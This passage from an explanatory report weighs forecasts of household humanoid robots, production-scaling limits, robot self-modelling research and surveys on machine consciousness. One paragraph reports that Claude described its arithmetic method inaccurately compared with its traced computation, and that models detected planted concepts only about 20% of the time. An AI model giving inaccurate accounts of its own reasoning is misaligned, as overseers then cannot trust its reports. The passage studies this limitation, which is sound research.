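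Company heads give the earliest dates. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Wang He, a Chinese executive at Galbot, thinks robotics could have its "ChatGPT moment" before the end of 2028, according to Parkiet. The newspaper uses the phrase for the point when robots reliably do everyday tasks in unfamiliar places.

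Forecasting websites let people with no product to sell make predictions. On Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is August 2030. Rivière and Denain judged that robots have significant limits, even in the laboratory, at the hardest part of that job, which is connecting cables inside the case. The forecast is 74% for *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new…*, a question about a robot that learns tasks from video and costs under $20,000. On Manifold, the forecast for *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* was 49% in December 2025.

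The table puts these beside forecasts from earlier sections.

| Who | Event | Date or probability | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Optimus does the dishes and takes out the trash | Between November 2027 and May 2028 | Gains from a short date |
| Alex Gajewski, Pantograph | A robot can assemble copies of itself | By about late 2028 | Gains from a short date |
| Wang He, Galbot | Robots reliably do everyday tasks in unfamiliar places | Possibly before the end of 2028 | Gains from a short date |
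| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics | AI robots are on a path to large-scale commercial use | 2030 or 2031 | Gains from a short date |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | Humanoids can do 80% of household tasks | By 2036 | Gains from a short date |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Tesla's robots are available to US consumers | May 2029 | No obvious stake |
| Manifold, December 2025 | Someone develops a reliable, general household robot | 49% before 2030 | No obvious stake |
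| Metaculus | A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video costs under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 | No obvious stake |
| Metaculus | Commercially available robots can build a PC unaided | August 2030 | No obvious stake |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | A robot can wire a new house | 2040 | Little |
| Rodney Brooks | Humanoid dexterity is still poor | Beyond 2036 | Has a rival kind of robot business |

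Many of these forecasts could be right at the same time. Optimus could wash dishes in 2028 even if Brooks is right about dexterity in general, and a family could buy a $15,000 robot in 2029 that learns from videos but makes too many mistakes to be useful. The Metaculus question about price requires that the robot can learn new tasks, but not that it does them reliably. Manifold's question requires high reliability, but the robot could cost a million dollars and exist only in a laboratory.

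Some of the predicted events are hard to recognise, such as the moment a company enters "a path" to large-scale commercial use. Wang Xingxing's forecast is clearer, but it doesn't specify which tasks make up the 80%, and they could be the easy ones. He also expects humanoids to "soon" do 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places from spoken or written commands, which sounds like a harder goal with an earlier date. He now thinks his biggest mistake of recent years was underestimating how fast AI would develop.

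Company heads with a product to sell have a reason to predict early dates, which attract customers, investors and staff. Predicting a late date mostly helps their competitors. Tony Zhao, head of Sunday, for example, told Business Insider that 2026 would be the year when the timeline for home robots shrank drastically because of Sunday's own breakthrough. Company heads may still be right, and may know about results that outsiders haven't seen.

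Sceptics also have commercial interests. Patryk Szymczak, who runs the Polish company Si Robotics, told Parkiet that a humanoid in every home is extremely unrealistic, because nobody will pay 100,000 zloty for a machine that might trip over a dog or a child. He sees better prospects for wheeled or tracked machines in industry, rescue and the military. Amulya Vishwanath, who worked on robotics at Nvidia before starting an investment fund, thinks engineers still have to put together the basic parts, such as motors, hands and pressure sensors, before a single AI model can run the whole robot.

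Forecasters on Metaculus have no obvious reason to prefer a particular date, but their forecasts change a good deal. In October 2025 they put the chance of a robot under $20,000 at about 42%, and they raised it to 74% before anyone had sold a robot that clearly met the description. Only 19 people had forecast the date for building a PC, so a few new forecasters could move it by years.

Forecasts of humanoid sales differ widely. IDC expects shipments to pass 510,000 humanoids by 2030, and TechNode's figure is 500,000. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 446,000 a year for China alone. These figures are close, although Morgan Stanley's excludes prototypes and robots that makers use themselves. But 23 forecasters in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected in late 2025 that 3.47 million would be sold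 for domestic tasks alone before 2031. If shipments grow steadily from 50,000 in 2026 to 510,000 in 2030, the five-year total is only about 1.1 million for all uses. Few humanoids now do any useful work, which makes it more likely that the 23 forecasters are much too optimistic than that the market researchers are much too cautious.

### How many robots could factories build?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how long it would take to mass-produce robots that could do most manual work. They put 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robot arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

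Humanoid production had been doubling every six months. If production starts at *N*₀ a year and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it reaches

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

If production doubled every six months, it would double 12 times in six years and reach 16,000 × 2¹², or about 65 million humanoids a year, in 2031. If it doubled every nine months instead, it would double only eight times and reach 16,000 × 2⁸, or about 4 million a year, one-sixteenth as many.

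Denain and Rivière warn against trusting the six-month figure. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Growth already seems to have slowed. Counterpoint expects shipments of just over 50,000 in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, shipments would reach about 15 million in 2031. IDC's forecast for 2030 implies that shipments will double only every 14 months from now on.

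A trend line also doesn't account for how the robots would be manufactured. Building a factory in China takes six to nine months at the fastest and usually 10 to 12, while in most Western countries it takes more than two years. Converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, 40,000 people to build them, and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. The car industry already operates on a larger scale than this.

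Parts are a tighter limit, especially reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a robot needs these sets of precision gears to turn that speed into enough force to lift a limb. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Six of them are planetary reducers, a type that suits joints such as the thigh. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if nobody else bought any. Production of another type, often used in elbows, leads to the same limit. Cameras, batteries and wiring are nowhere near running out.

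The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times 2025 production and roughly what IDC expects the world to ship in 2030. The limit could be lower for robots with better hands, which many roboticists consider the biggest gap. Denain and Rivière based their estimate on a fairly simple robot, while Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 motor units in each hand. If many makers copied that design, the number of reducers in each robot could triple or more, and existing suppliers might not have enough capacity to make gears small enough for fingers.

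Suppliers can expand, though. Reducers must be made with precision to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the ultra-clean rooms that chipmaking does. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. They think it could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand were overwhelming.

They then imagine that demand starts to surge at the end of 2027. Makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of rapid growth. Producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable to them. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

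These numbers depend on a surge that may never happen. Denain and Rivière estimate what could follow if robots became good enough by 2027, but they do not predict that robots will. One participant in Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* argues that the bodies of today's humanoids are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects. If so, makers would have to redesign the robot before it was worth building millions. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the expansion. Robots that could build factories and make reducers would speed it up, but only after companies had made a great many of them by ordinary means.

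Some companies are expanding before the surge. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to have the capacity to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, up from at most 1,000 on its pilot line, Parkiet reports. Hyundai and Kia have also committed to using about 50,000 of the robots in their own factories. This commitment makes the investment less risky, but early sales will be weak evidence of whether other customers find the robots worth the money. Boston Dynamics' finance chief, Amanda McMaster, thinks making the robots pay for themselves is harder than making enough of them.

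### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks that people who expect a quick takeover are mixing up four processes that run at very different speeds. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* gives a typical length for each.

Research takes 10 to 20 years to turn a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer; neural networks took about 60 years. Once the idea works, variations on it arrive every six months or so, and people can easily mistake that pace for the speed of the whole process. Hype can spread in less than a year. In mid-2025 Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, but soon afterwards they were on almost every bus that advertised AI.

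*Deployment*, from a well-engineered product to mass use, typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. In 1987, Brooks first heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. Almost forty years later, Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. *Economic change* takes more than 50 years of large-scale use, as it did for electricity in homes and for container shipping.

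By this account, humanoid robots are between research and deployment, and there is plenty of hype about them. A reliable household robot that went on sale in 2030 would not be in mass use until after 2050.

Wartime production is the obvious challenge to such a slow timetable. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after sudden surges in demand. In their comparison, a multiplier of 2 means production doubled in a year.

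| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 |

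In the cases they consider most comparable, the surge raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying this to humanoids gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. This is higher than their main estimate because it leaves out the specific delays from factories and reducers.

The table is good evidence that factories can expand much faster than Brooks's 20 years suggests, but weaker evidence about adoption. American engineers already knew how to build a fighter plane, and one customer wanted every plane the factories could make and would pay almost anything. Car factories switched to weapons because the government could redirect the whole economy, and production collapsed once the orders stopped. Even under these conditions, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing.

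Ukraine's drone makers began in small workshops and reached more than 2 million drones a year. Their growth is an imperfect guide to how fast autonomous robots could spread, because pilots steer most of these drones through a video link. Soldiers will also accept a cheap drone that fails fairly often, but a family will not accept a robot that occasionally drops a pan of boiling water.

Robot vacuum cleaners are a better test because households chose to buy them. Brooks's company launched the Roomba in 2002, and sales of wheeled robots took about two decades to reach tens of millions a year. That pace fits his rule for hardware almost exactly, even though robot vacuums are cheap and can do little damage.

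Smartphones spread much faster. Apple launched the first iPhone in 2007, and by 2013 companies were selling a billion smartphones a year. Brooks could fairly reply that people had been buying mobile phones since the 1980s, so the networks, shops and habits already existed. But that reply also shows a weakness in his rule, because the length of a deployment depends on the starting date chosen. Humanoids are thirty years into their deployment if it began in 1996, when Honda had one that climbed stairs, but deployment has yet to begin if it starts with the first product that works reliably in homes.

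His fifty-year estimate for economic change is harder to dismiss. The top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible for 2030 is 10 million humanoids a year. At that rate, making one for each of America's roughly 130 million households would take about 13 years, even if no other country bought any and none wore out.

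## Can anyone forecast a self-aware robot?

People can put a date on a self-aware robot only if "self-aware" means something they can measure. A robot learned a model of its own body in 2006, so the open question about self-models is how accurate they will become. Robots can also work out and report a few true facts about themselves. Survey respondents estimate a 50% chance of conscious experience in machines by 2050, but there is no agreed way to check whether a machine has it.

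### Robots that learn their own bodies

The robot of 2006 had four legs and eight motorised joints, and its software began with no plan of how the parts fitted together. It could sense only the angles of its joints and the tilt of its body. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines*, describe how it worked out its own shape:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
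2. The software builds 15 rival models of the body to explain the readings.
3. It searches for the movement on which the 15 models disagree most, because the result will rule out the largest number of wrong ones.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software revises the models.

After 16 movements, the software used the best model to plan a way of walking. Josh Bongard told Scientific American that the process was "a rough analogue of natural selection", since models that predict badly are discarded.

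Choosing the movements carefully helped the software get the layout of the body right in 13 of 30 runs, compared with seven or eight when the movements were random, but it was still wrong more than half the time. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The software estimated the length of the 9.7 cm stump with an average error of 2.2 cm, and found a limping gait that kept the robot moving. This was easier than working out the layout, because the software kept the layout it already had and only resized the limbs. Learning to walk by physical trial and error usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, but with a self-model, most of them can be simulated on a computer.

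Hod Lipson's laboratory, now at Columbia University, has since replaced the hand-written body simulations with neural networks. In a 2019 experiment, a robot arm made about 1,000 random movements. After less than 35 hours of training, its self-model matched the real arm to within about four centimetres, according to Columbia Engineering. The arm put balls into a glass every time when it could correct itself along the way, but Columbia Engineering reports that it succeeded 44% of the time when it had to rely on the model alone.

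*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to predict which points in space a whole robot arm would fill at any set of joint angles. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In simulation, the software planned 95 paths that it predicted would avoid an obstacle, and 92 of them did. The researchers also unplugged a motor on the real arm. The software worked out which joint had stuck, and at what angle, by comparing the shape the cameras recorded with the shape the model predicted. It then updated the model from 50 new observations in about eight minutes.

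That system needed five depth cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, used one ordinary camera, but they could check the model's accuracy only against flat images. Their method also needed a clean white background, which makes it harder for a robot to learn about its own arm in a kitchen than in a laboratory. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tries to remove that requirement by adding software that separates the robot from clutter.

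Self-modelling isn't always the best way to cope with damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) compares it with methods that adjust a robot's movements directly. Self-modelling needs a lot of data but can handle very large changes to the body, while the direct methods often assume that the damaged robot still behaves much like the intact one. Few commercial robots use either approach. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers typically train a humanoid's software in advance and then freeze it, although motors wear out and sensors drift.

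Lipson calls self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness" and admits that it is "trivial compared to that of humans" (Columbia Engineering). More recently, his laboratory has looked for a "self" that emerges in robots without being designed. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026) describes simulated robots trained to walk, turn on the spot and hop, one behaviour after another. A large group of artificial neurons stayed much the same while the rest reorganised for each new behaviour. Damaging this group hurt performance more than damaging neurons tied to a particular task. In robots trained only to walk, the stable group was small and hard to distinguish.

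The researchers argue that the robot is the only thing all the tasks share, so they call the stable group a minimal "self". But the tasks also shared a floor and gravity, so the group may partly represent those. One could test this by changing the robot's legs but not the floor, and then the floor but not the legs. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues do not claim that their robots are conscious.

### Robots that reason about themselves

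In July 2015 several news sites reported that a robot had become self-aware. Quartz ran the headline *Watch the moment when a really cute robot becomes self-aware*. The robot, one of three small humanoids in Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, had solved a puzzle devised by the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

In the puzzle, each of three robots swallows one of five pills. Two of the pills make a robot unable to speak, and the other three do nothing. A person asks the robots which kind they received, and accepts an answer only if it comes with a proof. Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, used taps on the head instead of pills and secretly muted two of the robots. At first none of the robots had enough information to prove anything. All three tried to say "I don't know", but only one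 made a sound. It detected its own voice, and its software could then complete a short proof:

- A robot that has taken a silencing pill cannot speak.
- I have just spoken.
- Therefore I did not take a silencing pill.

The robot then corrected itself: "Sorry, I know now!"

The proof is valid, and it is about the robot that made it. But the engineers had supplied the rule about the pills, the symbol for "I" and the rules of logic. In an earlier version on a computer screen, the engineers also gave the program the fact that it had spoken, so it didn't have to recognise its own voice. REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a blog post by a research group in Utrecht, called the news reports "a gross exaggeration". The group thought that the robot only had to remember what it had said, and that this is at most one requirement of self-consciousness.

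Bringsjord went further than the critics. According to the paper, he doesn't believe any of these robots are self-conscious, because he thinks no machine can have experiences. He aims to build machines that pass well-defined tests, regardless of what happens inside them. His laboratory had already written a program that passed a simulated mirror test. One of its rules was that if another agent twice makes the same movements as me at the same time, it is my reflection.

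Chen's damaged arm arguably does better than the talking robot. Its software can report that a particular motor has broken, and it bases that report on measurements of the arm, so a different fault should produce a different report. However, it can identify very few kinds of damage. It can distinguish a broken motor from a change of shape, but the researchers left for future work the cases where both happen at once.

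Language models, by contrast, can talk about themselves at any length, but it is hard to know what the talk is based on. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. When the researchers traced the computation, they found that the model had estimated the rough total, worked out the last digit separately, and then combined the two. In another Anthropic experiment that year, Jack Lindsey planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model named the planted concept about 20% of the time. So language models have some access to their own workings, but it was unreliable in these tests.

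This matters for robots because engineers now build many of them around a language model. If the readings from the joints go only to the part of the network that produces movements, the robot's spoken explanation of why a bowl fell is a guess. The test described earlier, in which someone secretly weakens a part of the robot and questions it again, would reveal this problem, and any laboratory with a robot could afford to run it.

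### Why is there no test for experience?

People assume that other people are conscious partly because they have similar bodies and brains. Buttazzo (2001) notes in *Artificial Consciousness* that this reasoning fails for a machine made of motors and circuits. An examiner can test intelligence through behaviour, but experience is an internal state that only its owner can observe. Behaviour has become weaker evidence of experience since then, because a language model trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any.

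Some researchers therefore look at how a system works instead of how it behaves. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2023. They took several scientific theories of consciousness and listed the features that are important in each. The list includes feedback connections, flexible pursuit of goals, interaction with an environment and a global workspace, which is a central store whose contents are available to all the other parts of the system. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system with these features.

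Turning such a report card into a probability takes one more step. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are rival theories, then

P(conscious) = Σ P(*T*ᵢ) × P(conscious | *T*ᵢ, the robot's features)

Suppose a robot has a global workspace but none of the other features that rival theories of consciousness require. Someone who gives the workspace theory a 40% chance of being right, for machines as well as brains, should think the robot is about 40% likely to be conscious, while someone who gives the theory 5% should say 5%. They agree about how the robot is built but disagree about the theory, and adding features to a machine does not help settle which theory is right.

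The items on the list also differ in how much they demand. Even a robot vacuum cleaner interacts with its environment.

### Does a conscious machine need a body?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trends, but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. Today's humanoid robots have arms and legs but don't have to keep themselves alive, so by Seth's standard they are hardly any closer to consciousness than a program in a data centre. His argument therefore doesn't imply that robots will be conscious before chatbots are.

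Giorgio Buttazzo, an Italian computer engineer, takes the opposite view in *Artificial consciousness* (2008). He argues that if consciousness is a product of information processing, it depends on the processing and not on the material that does it, so ordinary software could be conscious without a body. A common objection, quoted in Closer to Truth's *AI Consciousness*, is that simulating a brain would no more create consciousness than simulating a rainstorm would make anyone wet. Buttazzo accepts this for storms but argues that a simulated calculator really does add numbers, and he thinks the brain is like the calculator.

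Buttazzo and Seth disagree about whether simulating a brain would produce real experience or only imitate it, and building a better robot won't settle that. If a simulated brain said it was conscious, Buttazzo could count this as evidence for his view, while Seth could reply that a good simulation would say so whether or not it was conscious.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections to digital consciousness by how much they rule out. Some deny only that running the right program is enough, which leaves open that a digital machine could be conscious for another reason. Others point to practical obstacles. Bringsjord's position is stronger than either, and if he is right, the correct forecast is that no robot will ever be conscious.

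### What the dated forecasts predict

| Who | Event | Meaning of "self-aware" | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttazzo, 2001 | A personal computer has enough memory to simulate a human brain | Conscious experience, for which he thinks the memory is necessary but not sufficient | 2029 |
| Brooks, 2018 | A robot has "any real idea about its own existence" | Understanding of oneself | Not before 2050 |
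| 67 experts, 2025 | A computer system has subjective experience | Conscious experience | 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2100 |
| AI researchers and the US public, surveyed separately | An AI system has subjective experience | Conscious experience | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 |

Buttazzo's date comes from a calculation much like Moravec's, but with memory in place of speed. He assumed that the brain has 10¹² neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that a computer needs four bytes to store each connection. That makes 4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, which he rounded up to 5 × 10¹⁵ to allow for other data. The memory of a typical personal computer had been growing tenfold every four years, so he fitted the formula

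year = 1966 + 4 log₁₀(bytes)

and got 2029. He noticed that this was also the year of the war between humans and machines in the film *Terminator 2*.

The trend did not last. By Buttazzo's formula, a typical personal computer should have a million gigabytes of memory in 2026, but most have about 16. At the average pace since 1998, personal computers would reach his target in about 2096. Large data centres have already passed it. Companies have had clusters of 100,000 AI processors since 2024, and at 80 gigabytes per processor, such a cluster holds 8 million gigabytes. Whether Buttazzo's condition has been met therefore depends on the type of computer. Either way, meeting it is little evidence of consciousness, because he was predicting only when a precondition would be met.

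Even Buttazzo's precondition for a self-aware robot is doubtful. He assumed that consciousness appears suddenly once a brain is as complex as a human one, but many scientists now think that dogs and mice are conscious too. If a brain a thousandth as complex as ours is enough, his formula gives 2017 instead of 2029.

Brooks's forecast is about what robots will understand, not whether they will have experiences. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would have "any real idea about its own existence", or understand people's existence as a six-year-old does, before 2050. In July 2026 he listed the prediction as still open. He expects a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. In a 2011 interview that Closer to Truth quotes, he saw no reason why a conscious machine could not be made from silicon, and thought people fool themselves about how special their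 inner feelings are.

The word "real" will make the prediction hard to score. A language model can already explain that it is a program, that a company trained it and that people know things it doesn't. If it were connected to a robot, it could say the same about the robot. Brooks would presumably answer that the model has no real idea of any of this, but he hasn't specified what a robot would have to do to change his mind.

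The most detailed survey is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), conducted early in 2025 with 67 participants, including 18 who study digital minds, 18 who work on AI research or policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. It defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with or without a body, and asked only about systems whose capacity for wellbeing was at least roughly that of a typical human. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that one will ever exist. Participants expected the first to be an AI system based on machine learning, although they thought a simulated brain was more likely to be capable of experience. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

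A larger survey reduces that problem. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. Both groups gave a median of 2030 for a 10% chance of an AI system with subjective experience and 2050 for a 50% chance. This agreement is not very reassuring, because the researchers' dates would probably differ from the public's if professional knowledge helped much with this question. Individual answers also varied enormously. The researchers' mean year for a 10% chance was 2059, nearly three decades after the median, because some gave dates in the distant future.

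The date for one of these forecasts has already passed. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 4.5% probability that a digital mind would exist by 2025. The Brier score for that forecast, where lower is better, is 0.002 if none existed by then and 0.91 if one did. Nobody can say for certain which score is right, and the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 will have the same problem unless someone finds a test. These forecasts are useful evidence of how seriously people take the possibility, but forecasters can't build a track record with them as they can with forecasts about laundry.

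### What could funding do?

Funding clearly helps research on self-models. NASA and the National Science Foundation supported the four-legged robot, and DARPA helped pay for Chen's work. The equipment is cheap, since Hu's robot arms were 3D-printed and used an ordinary camera image. The research mostly lacks testing outside the laboratory. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark for humanoids that keep learning after they go into use, and found that existing safeguards largely don't cover changes to a robot's model of its own body. This matters because a robot with an incorrect model of where its elbow is could hit someone.

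A sponsor could also set a measurable target. For example, by 2030 a humanoid in a home should detect a weakened joint within an hour, report which joint it is and adjust its movements in at least 95 of 100 trials. People with different forecasts could then use the trial results to agree on whether the target was met.

Funding can pay for experiments on people that test rival theories of conscious experience against each other. In 2025 a large collaboration published tests of the global workspace theory and one of its main competitors on 256 people. Some results fitted each theory, and others contradicted important predictions of both. Studies like this could gradually change how much weight each theory deserves, and therefore the probabilities in a report card. But they cannot easily show whether a theory that works for human brains also applies to machines.

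Nobody can use the earlier formula for research effort to calculate how much sooner a bigger budget would produce a conscious robot, because the formula requires *T*, the number of years the work would take at today's pace. Nobody can estimate *T*, because nobody could tell when the work was finished. The Atom Project's backers would have faced this problem if they had wanted their robot child to have feelings as well as skills. A prize for passing a test of consciousness would not solve it, since the winner might be a program written to pass the test, as Bringsjord's openly was.
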